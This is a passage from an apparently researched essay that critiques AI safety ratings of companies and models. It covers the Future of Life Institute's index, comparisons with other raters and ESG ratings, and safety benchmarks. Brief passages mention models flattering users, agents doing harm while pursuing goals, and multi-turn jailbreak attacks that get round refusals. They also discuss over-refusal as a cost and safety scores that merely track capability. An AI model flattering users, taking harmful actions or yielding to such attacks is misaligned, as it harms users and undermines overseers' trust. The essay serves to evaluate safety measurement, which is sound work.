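| Governance and Accountability | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Information Sharing | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 16 | 4 |

Some indicators could go in another column, but only four measure the behaviour of models directly, and all four are benchmarks created by other organizations. If a reviewer weighted the nine indicators in Current Harms equally, these four would make up about 7% of the overall grade. Most of the evidence on conduct also comes from company documents. For example, the institute learns whether a company tested its model for biological dangers by reading the company's own report on the model.

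Relying on company documents is a problem because one of the Future of Life Institute's main findings is that leaders' reassuring messages diverge from what their companies do, "making stated commitments an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice." Reviewers could correct for this where they had evidence of both what a company said and what it did. For example, Meta's whistleblowing policy is reasonable as written, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. For many indicators, though, they had only the documents. These still have some value, because it is easier to hold a company to a written promise.

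Meta scored higher overall than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, even though it got a D- in Current Harms and they each got a C-. Meta has a published safety framework, which the other two lack, and it documents its testing and governance better.

The grades don't establish that the Chinese models behave better than Meta's, because the institute had no results for Meta's model, Muse Spark, on any of the four benchmarks. The reviewers' published comments on Meta are about children's safety, including a $375 million jury finding, and about sexual companion chatbots. xAI got an F and Google DeepMind got a C, although xAI's average score equalled Google DeepMind's on three of the benchmarks and was better on the fourth. (One of these averages is suspect, since Google DeepMind's 0.77 is lower than all four category scores listed beneath it.) The reviewers criticised xAI because people had reportedly used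 its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexual images of minors on a large scale. That is a good reason to fail a company whatever its test scores, but it means that some of the grades in this domain were decided by incidents rather than measured behaviour.

Incidents are closer to actual harm than policies are. But counting them fairly is difficult, because a company with many users will attract more lawsuits than a small one with an equally safe product, and the institute describes no adjustment for this. The institute also has to decide which company is responsible for each incident. Reviewers counted several lawsuits about Character.AI's chatbots against Google DeepMind. Google says Character.AI is a separate company that designed and managed its own models, but Google was called a "co-creator" in one of the lawsuits because it had contributed money, staff and technology.

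Other indicators partly reflect the rules of the country a company is in. Chinese companies get credit for marking AI-generated text and images, which a national standard requires. The institute says that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. The reason for the labels doesn't matter to someone who only wants to recognise fake images, but it does matter to anyone trying to predict how a company would act where no law applies.

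### What the institute cannot check

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims, so it assumes that official reports are true. If two companies ran the same tests and one exaggerated them, that company would probably get the better grade, unless a journalist or whistleblower exposed it.

The index also has difficulty telling poor disclosure from poor practice. Companies say so little about how they protect their model weights from theft that the institute does not try to grade this protection, although it was one of the two aims of Anthropic's ASL-3 standard. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all got an F in Governance and Accountability, where some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" and others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. An F can therefore mean either that reviewers found something terrible,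 as with xAI's images, or that they found very little to evaluate.

Individual reviewers' grades are confidential. This may help academics to be blunt about companies they deal with, but it prevents outsiders from checking how closely the reviewers agree. Three reviewers who all give a C produce an average of 2.0, and so do three who give a B, a C and a D. In the second case, the company's grade would depend heavily on who was on the panel. The institute could publish the range of grades in each domain without naming the reviewers.

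Anthropic's grades were also out of date when they were published. They are based mostly on Claude Opus 4.7, but the company had already released a newer model, Fable 5, in June. xAI's grades don't describe any single model, because the reviewers used Grok 4.1 for dangerous capabilities, Grok 4.2 for watermarking and Grok 4.3 for benchmarks.

Past incidents cannot show whether a better grade predicts less harm, because a bad record already lowers a company's grade. A fair check would have to use incidents that happened after the reviewers had finished.

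### Criteria that some would contest

One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. According to the Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute issued that statement itself, so it is grading companies partly on whether they support its own campaign. Another indicator gives companies credit for answering the institute's survey, and a third covers their stance on safety regulation. Someone who thinks a ban would be a mistake, or that a particular bill is badly written, will not consider a company irresponsible for opposing it.

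The statement on superintelligence can hardly have affected the ranking. If a reviewer weighted the ten indicators in Information Sharing equally, the statement would count for one-sixtieth of the overall grade and could change that grade by at most about 0.07 points. Existential Safety affects the grades more because it is a whole domain, and all nine companies did badly in it. Without it, Anthropic would have scored about 2.9, a B-, but the top four would have stayed in the same order. A reader who thinks the danger of losing control of AI is exaggerated should find the grades too harsh, but would have little reason to rank the leading companies differently.

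A broader worry is that the Future of Life Institute is a campaigning organization. Its home page carries the slogan "Fighting for a human future" and promotes a "Pro-Human AI Declaration". The reviewers decide the grades, but the institute chooses the indicators, the evidence and the reviewers. It says it picked reviewers without conflicts of interest, but they can still have strong opinions. Sneha Revanur, for instance, runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk.

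Campaigners can be right, and people who worry about a danger are often the ones who have studied it, but other experts might well weigh the same evidence differently. The panel wants Anthropic to restore its pledge to pause, for example, whereas Williams and Freund came to favour dropping it. Reviewers also explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case, although xAI has promised to deploy AI for the military "without ideological constraints". The institute deserves credit for publishing all the evidence it gave its panel, because anyone who suspects bias can give the same evidence to other experts and compare the grades.

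### Mistral's objection

Mistral, the French company that came last, told the news agency AFP that the ranking suits closed models and penalises "open-weight" ones, which users can download and modify (Boursorama, *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*). Businesses that use an open model decide how to adjust and deploy it, and can build the safety controls their setting requires. This resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety depends on context.

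The objection is fair for at least one indicator, on which companies score better if they prevent users from removing a model's safeguards. A company that gives away its weights can hardly do that. But another indicator favours open models, because a company scores better if customers can run its best model privately on their own computers, which is possible with Mistral's but not Anthropic's.

Releasing model weights doesn't explain most of Mistral's result. Z.ai also releases the weights of its best model, and it came fifth. Mistral had the worst average on all four benchmarks among the eight companies with results. A company that releases weights can also still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy. Tegmark told AFP that the institute had contacted Mistral many times but that it did not answer the survey. Mistral replies that it complies with the EU's AI law. That may well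 be true despite its result, since the index does not test for legal compliance.

Mistral's argument is more useful as advice to readers. A French bank that downloads a Mistral model, adjusts it and adds its own filters has built a different system, and Mistral's F does not apply to that system.

### Whether grades push companies to improve

The Future of Life Institute argued in the index's Winter 2025 edition that making companies' practices visible and comparable strengthens their incentive to behave responsibly. If this works, the index could be useful even if the grades are imprecise, because companies may improve their practices when they expect to be graded.

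Some evidence suggests that companies respond to the index. The Winter edition advised Meta to complete the survey, which it had not done, and Meta completed the next one. Anthropic had promised to publish its whistleblowing policy, and by the summer it had. These changes were fairly easy. The institute asked Anthropic and OpenAI for measurable danger thresholds in the winter, and had to ask both again in the summer. xAI did not return the survey, for the first time since the index began.

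Several companies updated their safety frameworks in those months, but legal deadlines were approaching in the United States and the EU, so they might have done so without any grades. The institute's website says companies can improve their scores "with relatively modest effort" by following its advice. Some of that advice, such as restoring the pledge to pause, would take much more effort. A company that wants a better grade with the least effort will start by answering the survey and signing another code of practice, and of these only the survey answers give outsiders new information.

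### Why grades change between editions

The index has changed a good deal since the first edition, which covered six companies. The second, in July 2025, had 34 indicators. The third dropped two that were based on one-off tests nobody could repeat on newer models, and added others about voluntary commitments. The fourth kept everything from the third and added two indicators to Current Harms, for incidents and military use. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have held the top three places in each of the last three editions. No company scored above a D for Existential Safety in the second and third editions, and the best grade in the fourth was a D+.

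| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | -0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | -0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | -0.07 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | -0.52 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | -0.24 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | -0.55 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | -0.11 |

Meta probably did improve. Besides answering the survey, it ran more internal and external tests and published a more detailed safety framework. But OpenAI dropped from C+ to C because it lost 0.03 points, which happened to move it across a grade boundary.

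DeepSeek lost more than half its score, but it's unclear whether the company got worse. DeepSeek, Z.ai and xAI all fell from a D to an F in Governance and Accountability, where the indicators had stayed the same. There was little evidence about any of them, and xAI had supplied less than before. All three companies may have deteriorated, but it is at least as likely that the reviewers gave them less benefit of the doubt. Two of the panel's eight members from the winter had also left, and one new member had joined.

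Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C+ to B- even though, between the two grades, the company had dropped its main pledge to pause. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The others may have given more weight to the outside reviews and regular Risk Reports in the new policy, but we can't tell without their individual grades. A reader who saw only the overall grade would think that Anthropic's commitments had become stronger.

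Grades can also fall because models become more dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from a B to a C+ in Risk Assessment, again with the same indicators. Grades in that domain depend on how well serious harms are under control, so a company whose models become more capable has to test them better to keep its grade.

The institute had not published a Winter 2026 edition by early October 2026. The previous winter's edition came out in December. For the next edition, the institute could separate some of these explanations by having the new panel also grade a few companies on the old evidence. If the panel gave DeepSeek's 2025 file an F, the change of reviewers would explain most of the company's apparent decline.

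## Whether different company ratings agree

Organizations that rate many of the same AI companies do not all put the same company first. The Future of Life Institute and the nonprofit SaferAI both put Anthropic first, while a team led from Stanford University puts IBM first. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored companies' public conduct against the White House commitments of 2023 and put OpenAI first with 83%, against an average of 52%. The disagreement matters because the institute's grades depend partly on who sits on its panel, and similar results from different methods would have given readers less reason to worry about the opinions of one panel.

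### What the other raters measure

SaferAI rates only companies' published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a commitment such as "we will". Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%, and the median across all twelve was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best passage on every criterion would score only 51%.

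These percentages measure what companies promise, because SaferAI's researchers only read documents. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) nevertheless told readers that 100% meant a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary way, and SaferAI's own scale does use the word "implementation". Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well for having danger thresholds even if it set them too high to catch anything. They also report that xAI released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 with hacking abilities above the thresholds in the company's draft framework. xAI left those thresholds out of the final framework, which it published in August.

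A company can avoid a low score from SaferAI by publishing nothing. Mistral and Z.ai promised frameworks at the 2024 Seoul summit but had not published them, so neither has a score. The scores are also somewhat dated. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, but Anthropic's 34% is for its May 2025 policy, which still contained the main pledge to pause.

AI Lab Watch is the work of one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, who worries that future AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Stein-Perlman (2025) lists things companies could do to improve safety, and weights each by its importance and by how much it reveals about a company. He calls the scores and weights "largely judgment calls". *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* announced the current version. In it he wrote "I don't feel great about the numbers" and said he saw the site mostly as a collection of information. When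 a reader asked what a score of 37% would even mean, he defended the numbers as much better than nothing, because they convey information that a more cautious format would lose. He last updated the site in September 2025, so it is now more useful as a record of what companies had done by then than as a guide to what they do today.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rates each of 13 companies on disclosure, using 100 questions. A company gets a point for each question on which it discloses enough. Of the questions, 34 concern what went into the model, such as training data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use afterwards. A company can earn points by revealing how much water it used in training or how it organizes its staff, though neither is much help in judging whether its model is dangerous.

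Companies scored an average of 41 for transparency, 17 points lower than in 2024, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers had also made several questions harder, so companies did not necessarily become that much more secretive.

### Comparing two rankings

Eight companies appear in both the latest Transparency Index and the Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two raters order the same companies. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

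| Company | Future of Life Institute score | Rank | Stanford CRFM score | Rank | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | 46 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | 35 | 3 | 1 |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 3 | 41 | 2 | 1 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | 31 | 5 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 5 | 26 | 6 | 1 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 6 | 14 | 8 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 7 | 32 | 4 | 9 |
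| Mistral | 0.33 | 8 | 18 | 7 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 18. For *n* companies, the coefficient is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), which here is 1 − 108/504, or about 0.79. If the two orders were unrelated, a coefficient this high would occur one or two times in a hundred.

Most of the agreement comes from the gap between the top three companies and the rest. Among the other five, the coefficient falls to 0.2. Someone choosing between Claude and Grok would make the same choice using either index, but the two indexes rank DeepSeek and Alibaba in opposite orders.

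The coefficient of 0.79 is based on only eight companies, so adding or removing one can change it substantially. Without DeepSeek, it rises to 0.93. IBM scored 95 for transparency, the highest in that index's history, but the Future of Life Institute does not grade IBM because the institute mainly selects companies with the most capable models. Adding IBM to the original eight would raise the coefficient to 0.85 if it also came first in the institute's ranking, but lower it to 0.25 if it came last. The top three companies for transparency all sell mainly to other businesses, and none is in the institute's index, so the 0.79 is weak evidence about companies of that kind.

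The indexes also looked at different models. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 3, all of which were old by the time the institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026. The delay doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, because the institute's previous edition came out in the same month as Stanford's, December 2025, and agreed with it no more closely. For the seven companies in all three sets of results, the coefficient with Stanford's ranking was 0.71 for the previous edition and 0.75 for the newer one.

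The Transparency Index agrees far better with the institute's ratings than with its own first edition. Stanford has rated six companies in all three editions. Among those six, Meta ranked first and OpenAI second in 2023, but by 2025 Meta was last and OpenAI second to last. The rank correlation between the 2023 and 2025 orders is about −0.66. Both the questions and the companies themselves changed over that period. Meta's score halved in a year, while AI21 Labs went from 25 points in 2023 to 66 in 2025. An old ranking can therefore be badly misleading even if the raters made no mistakes.

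### Shared evidence

Some of the AI ratings share sources, so they are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute takes its four Safety Frameworks indicators from SaferAI, which also gave it the evidence behind SaferAI's own ratings. For technical safety research, which is part of the Existential Safety domain, the institute relies on AI Lab Watch's tracking and adds newer work and missing companies. The institute discloses this, and its own reviewers still decide the grades. But if SaferAI overlooked a passage in a company's policy, the reviewers could easily miss it too. The institute and SaferAI rank the five companies they share almost identically, with only Meta and Google DeepMind changing places, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because the two ratings use some of the same evidence.

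The institute's index and Stanford's both rely heavily on what companies publish, though the institute did not build its index on Stanford's scores in this way. They also cover many of the same topics, including whistleblower protection, outside testing, rewards for finding flaws, and the standing instructions that companies give their chatbots. A company that publishes a lot about itself will tend to score well on both.

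Willingness to answer questions may be just as important. Google, OpenAI and Meta filled in the institute's survey and sent Stanford a report. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did neither. Anthropic answered the institute but left Stanford's team to gather the information itself. The four companies that answered the institute's survey also received its four highest ratings out of the eight. Wan and colleagues found that companies which prepared their own reports and engaged more with the team scored considerably higher, and concluded that the scores depend a good deal on effort. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, which would make cooperation a useful sign, but a careless company with a good communications department could also cooperate.

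Averaging several raters' scores cancels out most of their mistakes if those mistakes are independent. With three equally accurate raters, the average has a third of a single rater's error variance (the typical squared error) if their errors are unrelated, but 87% of it if their errors have a correlation of 0.8, so the two extra raters hardly help. A high correlation between the scores doesn't show whether the raters' errors are independent, because raters agree both when they are right and when they are wrong for the same reason.

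### What environmental and social ratings show

Investors have had a similar problem for decades with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six prominent raters on the same 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. The paper puts the correlation between credit ratings at 0.99. *Peer Groups Matter* (2026) counts more than 140 ESG raters worldwide as of 2022 and reports that they still disagree significantly.

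Credit raters have an easier job than ESG raters because they all estimate the probability that a borrower will default, and they work from accounts that follow well-developed standards. ESG raters have to decide what good conduct is, and companies have wide discretion over what to report. AI raters face much the same problems. A coefficient of 0.79 between two of them is therefore a little surprising, although a coefficient based on eight AI companies is far less certain than one based on 924 firms.

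To find out why the raters disagreed, Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, worked out how each rater combined them, and split the disagreement into three parts. Differences in measurement, or how raters assess the same attribute, accounted for 56%. For example, one rater might judge a firm's treatment of workers by how many of them leave, and another by how many take it to court. Differences in scope, or which attributes a rater considers, accounted for 38%. Differences in weights, or how much each attribute counts, accounted for 6%.

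AI ratings differ in all three ways. Stanford and the institute both judged DeepSeek reasonably, but their ratings differ, largely in scope. Stanford gave DeepSeek some credit for describing its model, while Google and OpenAI got none. DeepSeek also lets anyone download its models. The institute gave it an F for Safety Frameworks because it has not published one.

Raters can measure different things under the same heading. On whistleblowing, Stanford looks at what a company discloses about its protections. The institute also looks at how the company has treated people who spoke up, so it marked Meta down despite a reasonable written policy. Raters can disagree even when they start from the same indicators. SaferAI scored Meta's framework one point above Google DeepMind's because Meta describes specific threats, while Google DeepMind relies more on phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary".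 The institute's panel gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, though it was grading later versions of the frameworks.

The weights a rating gives its criteria affect the ranking mostly when companies have similar scores. SaferAI gives equal weight to its four groups of criteria, one of which is risk governance. If it halved the weight of governance, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic, 33% to 32%. But no choice of weights could put Cohere, which came last, ahead of Anthropic, because Cohere's best group score is 12% and Anthropic's worst is 21%.

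Differences in scope probably matter more for AI ratings than for ESG ratings, because ESG raters all claim to measure roughly the same thing, whereas SaferAI and Stanford openly measure different things. The coefficient between their ratings is only 0.54 for the six companies they both cover. Where their own ratings differ from those of other raters, Stelling and colleagues say the assessments complement rather than contradict one another. This is fair, but it is also a reason not to average the scores, since nobody could say what the average measured.

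ESG raters that thought well of a firm in one category tended to score it highly in the others. This "rater effect" explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after allowing for the firm and the category. It could also affect AI panels, since the institute's reviewers know the companies' reputations and most of them grade more than one domain. Mistral's five Fs and a D- may reflect consistently poor practice, or a poor impression in one domain may have lowered its grades in others. Stanford's narrow factual questions leave less room for this effect.

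### What agreement would prove

If raters who gathered their evidence separately agreed, their ranking would be unlikely to reflect merely one panel's taste. Two teams with different questions both ranked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind highest, which supports the more modest conclusion that these companies probably document their safety work better than the others in both indexes.

Agreement between ratings would not prove that the highest-rated companies' models are safer. Before the financial crisis of 2008, the major credit agencies agreed in giving their top grade to thousands of American mortgage securities that they later downgraded to junk. Anyone can eventually check a credit rating against whether the borrower repaid or defaulted, but AI ratings have no such routine check. The AI raters also overlook some of the same things. For example, none of them inspects how well a company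 protects its models from theft. Stanford considers what the company says about this protection, SaferAI considers what the company has promised, and the institute does not grade it.

Berg and colleagues argue that conflicting ratings give companies mixed signals and so weaken their incentive to improve. Anthropic, for example, could raise its transparency score by describing its training data and its grade from the institute by restoring its pledge to pause, but neither step would necessarily improve the other rating. Even so, Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardizing ESG ratings, because this would lock in an imperfect measure and make it easier for firms to manipulate. They also find that the scores are informative despite the disagreement.

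It would be better to standardize what companies disclose, as the 2022 paper suggests for ESG. If every AI developer had to publish the same kinds of facts about its tests and incidents, raters would have less reason to reward the companies that write the most. Raters could still disagree about which facts matter, so a company would find it harder to get good ratings from all of them by gaming one test.

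## Scoring models on safety benchmarks

Company ratings depend heavily on what companies write about themselves. Safety benchmarks instead score a model's replies to researchers' requests, so the results at least describe behaviour. For years, few of these tests were widely used. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used on leading models by March 2024. Kaiyom and colleagues tried to create a common standard by running 24 models through the same five tests. Testing has grown since then, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that it is still not keeping up with deployment.

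The most prominent recent attempt is the Safety Index, which the comparison company Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026 to help people choose models. The hospital manager could learn little about Claude from Anthropic's C+, but might expect to learn more from a score for the model itself.

### How the Safety Index works

The index measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), it combines versions of four public evaluations (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) with the company's own, AA-Safety-Adversarial, which tests whether a model still refuses harmful requests when someone uses common tricks to get around its refusals.

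Artificial Analysis sends each model harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because a model that refused everything would come first if only refusals counted. The harmless requests are of the same type as the harmful ones, since a model could tell a request for a bomb from a request for a cake recipe by looking for alarming words. *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026), by Scale AI, the company behind FORTRESS, gives a harder example. An analyst at a defence agency asks a model to summarise public reports on an accident at a chemical plant, then asks how to cause one, presenting this as a training exercise. A good model answers the first request and declines the second, although both are about the same subject.

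Each model gets two percentages, the share of harmful requests it refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers. Artificial Analysis averages them, giving more weight to refusals. If this is a weighted arithmetic mean, the score is *w* × refusals + (1 − *w*) × answers, where *w* is the weight on refusals.

Suppose model A refuses 98% of harmful requests but answers only 60% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90% and answers 95%.

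| Weight on refusals | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 79.0 | 92.5 |
| 0.7 | 86.6 | 91.5 |
| 0.8 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| 0.9 | 94.2 | 90.5 |

A scores 8 points higher than B on refusing and 35 points lower on answering, so B leads until the weight on refusals passes 35/43, or about 0.81. A should rank first only if one point of refusals is worth more than about 4.4 points of answers.

Whether it is worth that much depends on how the model is used. Staff in a hospital's poisons unit routinely ask about lethal doses. If they send 1,000 harmless questions for every harmful one, A will wrongly refuse about 400 of them and B about 50, and neither is likely to answer the harmful one. A public chatbot might get 100 harmful requests for every 1,000 similar harmless ones. A would answer 2 of the harmful requests and B would answer 10, a difference that could easily justify A's extra refusals if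 the subject is nerve agents. Because no single weight suits both uses, the separate refusal rates that Artificial Analysis also charts are more useful to someone who knows what requests to expect.

### What the score leaves out

The index covers only part of a longer list of risks that NVIDIA and Microsoft published in October 2026. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) presents that list as a guide for businesses that use open-weight models. The list has five areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction and bias. The first version of the index tests whether models help with harms such as hacking, self-harm, child abuse, and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which Artificial Analysis describes as "near universally condemned harms with no legitimate use". The index deliberately leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological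 preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and privacy, where it depends on context.

The narrow scope makes the results easier to accept, since hardly anyone thinks a model should help build a nerve agent. But it probably also makes models look better, because developers have trained them for years to refuse weapons requests. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025), which introduces a commercial testing platform, scored 20 models in ten areas. Their average scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%, and they did well in established areas such as misinformation.

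A more serious omission is malicious tool calls, the harmful actions a model might take through software it controls. Artificial Analysis introduces the index by mentioning recent incidents in which models did harm while persistently pursuing their goals, but it leaves tool calls to a future version. A high refusal rate doesn't protect against an agent that does damage while carrying out a reasonable request. For example, the hospital might let a model reorganise its appointments, and the model might delete half of them.

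### Comparing systems with bare models

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' own services, which may include filters that block a request before the model answers. It runs open-weight models on local computers without such filters. The index therefore compares some whole systems with models alone. Sun and colleagues found that existing definitions often blur the distinction between models and systems.

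The company does this to simulate what a motivated attacker could do. An attacker can download an open model and run it without filters, but can only reach a closed model through a provider's service. This is a fair way to estimate how much releasing a model helps criminals. The method also suits Scale AI's defence analyst, who works on a network cut off from the internet, where no outside company can filter anything.

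This scoring is less fair to a bank that adds good filters of its own to an open model. A different problem with closed models is that their makers can change the filters at any time. Artificial Analysis charts open models separately, and comparisons within that chart are more reliable than comparisons between open and closed models.

### Partners who also make models

Artificial Analysis launched the index with more than 20 partners, including model developers such as NVIDIA, Microsoft, AI21 and NAVER. It says the first version covers the harms that industry partners identified as most concerning. These companies know a lot about how people misuse models, and a shared list of risks makes results easier to compare. But they have an interest in which harms the index covers, and their own models may appear in the rankings.

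There is no evidence that any partner influenced a score, but a partner could benefit without doing so, by knowing early what would earn a high score. NVIDIA launched a set of tools called Model Risk Bench on the same day as the index. The tools combine definitions of risks, tests for those risks and extra training to reduce them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). Artificial Analysis built the same definitions into its index. Developers outside the group can also use the tools, which NVIDIA put on the software-sharing site GitHub.

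### When safety scores follow general ability

A model's safety score can rise simply because the model has become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) investigated how common this is. The title refers to presenting something else, such as a gain in general capability, as progress in safety.

The researchers first gave each model a capability score, based on 12 benchmarks of abilities such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled the results to give every benchmark the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which models differ most. For 26 chat models, this one combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation in results, so a model that was good at one task tended to be good at the others. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the best, scored 4.85, while the much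 smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

Ren and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between these capability scores and the same models' results on each safety benchmark. For comparison, they note that math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 0.82. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. A safety benchmark that correlated this strongly with the capability scores would be hard to distinguish from another capability test. They counted correlations below 0.4 as low.

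About half of the safety benchmarks had high correlations with capability:

| Correlation with capability | What the benchmarks test |
|---|---|
| High | Whether people prefer the model's answers; truthfulness; help with supervising other models; resistance to a fixed list of attacks |
| Low | Bias; resistance to attacks adapted to the model; most measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy |
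| Negative | Flattery of the user; lack of knowledge useful for weapons |

The figure was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which a second model grades answers to 80 questions, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Both tests are meant to measure how well a model is aligned with human preferences, but people prefer clever answers, so a developer could raise either score by training a bigger model.

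When a safety score correlates highly with capability, an improvement in the score may still be real, because a more capable model may make fewer false statements. But a buyer who already knows how capable the model is learns little more from the score. A high score can also mislead the buyer into expecting the model to be safer in other ways. In the same study, more capable models tended to flatter users more and had more knowledge that would be useful for making weapons. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either, as Ren and colleagues point out. A test that gave random scores wouldn't correlate with capability.

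When the researchers presented the paper online, a reader objected that the correlations may only reflect how AI has developed. More capable models tend to be newer, and their developers may have done more safety work on them, so that work, rather than the models' greater capability, could have raised the scores. The reader added that if developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the negative correlation for weapons would turn positive without any change to the benchmark. Someone could also lower the correlation by choosing which models to include.

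One of the researchers largely accepted this, replying that the correlations don't show what causes what, depend on the models chosen and may not hold for later models. He defended them as a practical starting point for predicting which safety problems will remain as models improve, and said that comparisons work best among models trained with similar techniques. That is a reasonable case for using the method to help researchers decide what to work on. A correlation is a much weaker basis for judging a particular benchmark, because it could change even if the benchmark's questions stayed the same.

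The strongest models in the study are from the Llama-3 generation, so its exact figures shouldn't be applied to the models of late 2026. The researchers expected some correlations to change. For example, truthfulness had seemed less connected to capability among weaker models. Artificial Analysis now charts safety scores and refusal rates against its measure of intelligence, so readers can look for the same pattern among current models. Its combined score could well depend more on capability than the refusal rate alone does, because a model has to understand requests to tell harmful ones from harmless ones that look similar.

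Current models still rank differently under fixed and adapted attacks. The security company Cisco, another partner of the index, tested 15 closed models with single requests and with conversations in which the attacker kept trying. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models were the best at refusing single requests, but that attacks in longer conversations succeeded least often against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

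### Letter grades for models

Several organizations turn models' test results into grades or verdicts, as the Future of Life Institute does for companies. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, grades models and systems on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent. It bases the grades mostly on comparisons with reference models, so an unchanged system could drop a grade if the reference models became much safer.

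MLCommons says its tests have only "negative predictive power", meaning that a bad result reveals a weakness but a good one does not establish safety. The prompts are artificial, because experts wrote them to be clear-cut and easy to assess. *AILuminate*, the report that introduced the benchmark, adds that the tests cover only single exchanges and that the evaluator's judgments of the replies are uncertain. MLCommons sometimes lists a model twice, once by itself and once as part of a system, and tells readers to use the grade for the configuration they have. Artificial Analysis could do the same for open models by also testing them with commonly used filters.

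The *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026), from the research group EuroSafeAI, grades 17 models. A model gets an A for 80 points or more, a B for 65 to 79, a C for 50 to 64 and a D below that. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the only A. Fifteen models got a B, including all four from DeepSeek and two of the three from xAI, although the Future of Life Institute gave both companies an F.

The two results are compatible because EuroSafeAI tests models, while the institute grades companies. EuroSafeAI checks whether models uphold human rights principles, endorse democracy, describe history accurately and avoid socially harmful actions. A chatbot can give good answers about democracy, for example, whatever its maker's policies are. The institute bases its grades mostly on the companies' documents and conduct.

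The Bs are also less impressive than they look. EuroSafeAI names four criteria, but its table gives three scores for each model, and the total is their mean. On the second score, 15 of the 17 models got 87 or more, so it raised nearly every model's grade but did little to distinguish between them.

| Model | Three scores | Mean and grade | Without the second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74, 100, 68 | 81 (A) | 71 (B) |
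| GPT-5.5 | 59, 100, 68 | 76 (B) | 63.5 (C) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 55, 96, 68 | 73 (B) | 61.5 (C) |
| Grok 4.20 | 53, 96, 63 | 71 (B) | 58 (C) |
| Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent | 50, 68, 63 | 60 (C) | 56.5 (C) |

Without that score, only the two Claude models would get a B, and the other 15 would get a C. EuroSafeAI may have good reasons to include the score, and it calls its data preliminary. But a reader who sees "certificate" and a B is unlikely to guess that the grade depends so much on a test on which most models get nearly perfect scores.

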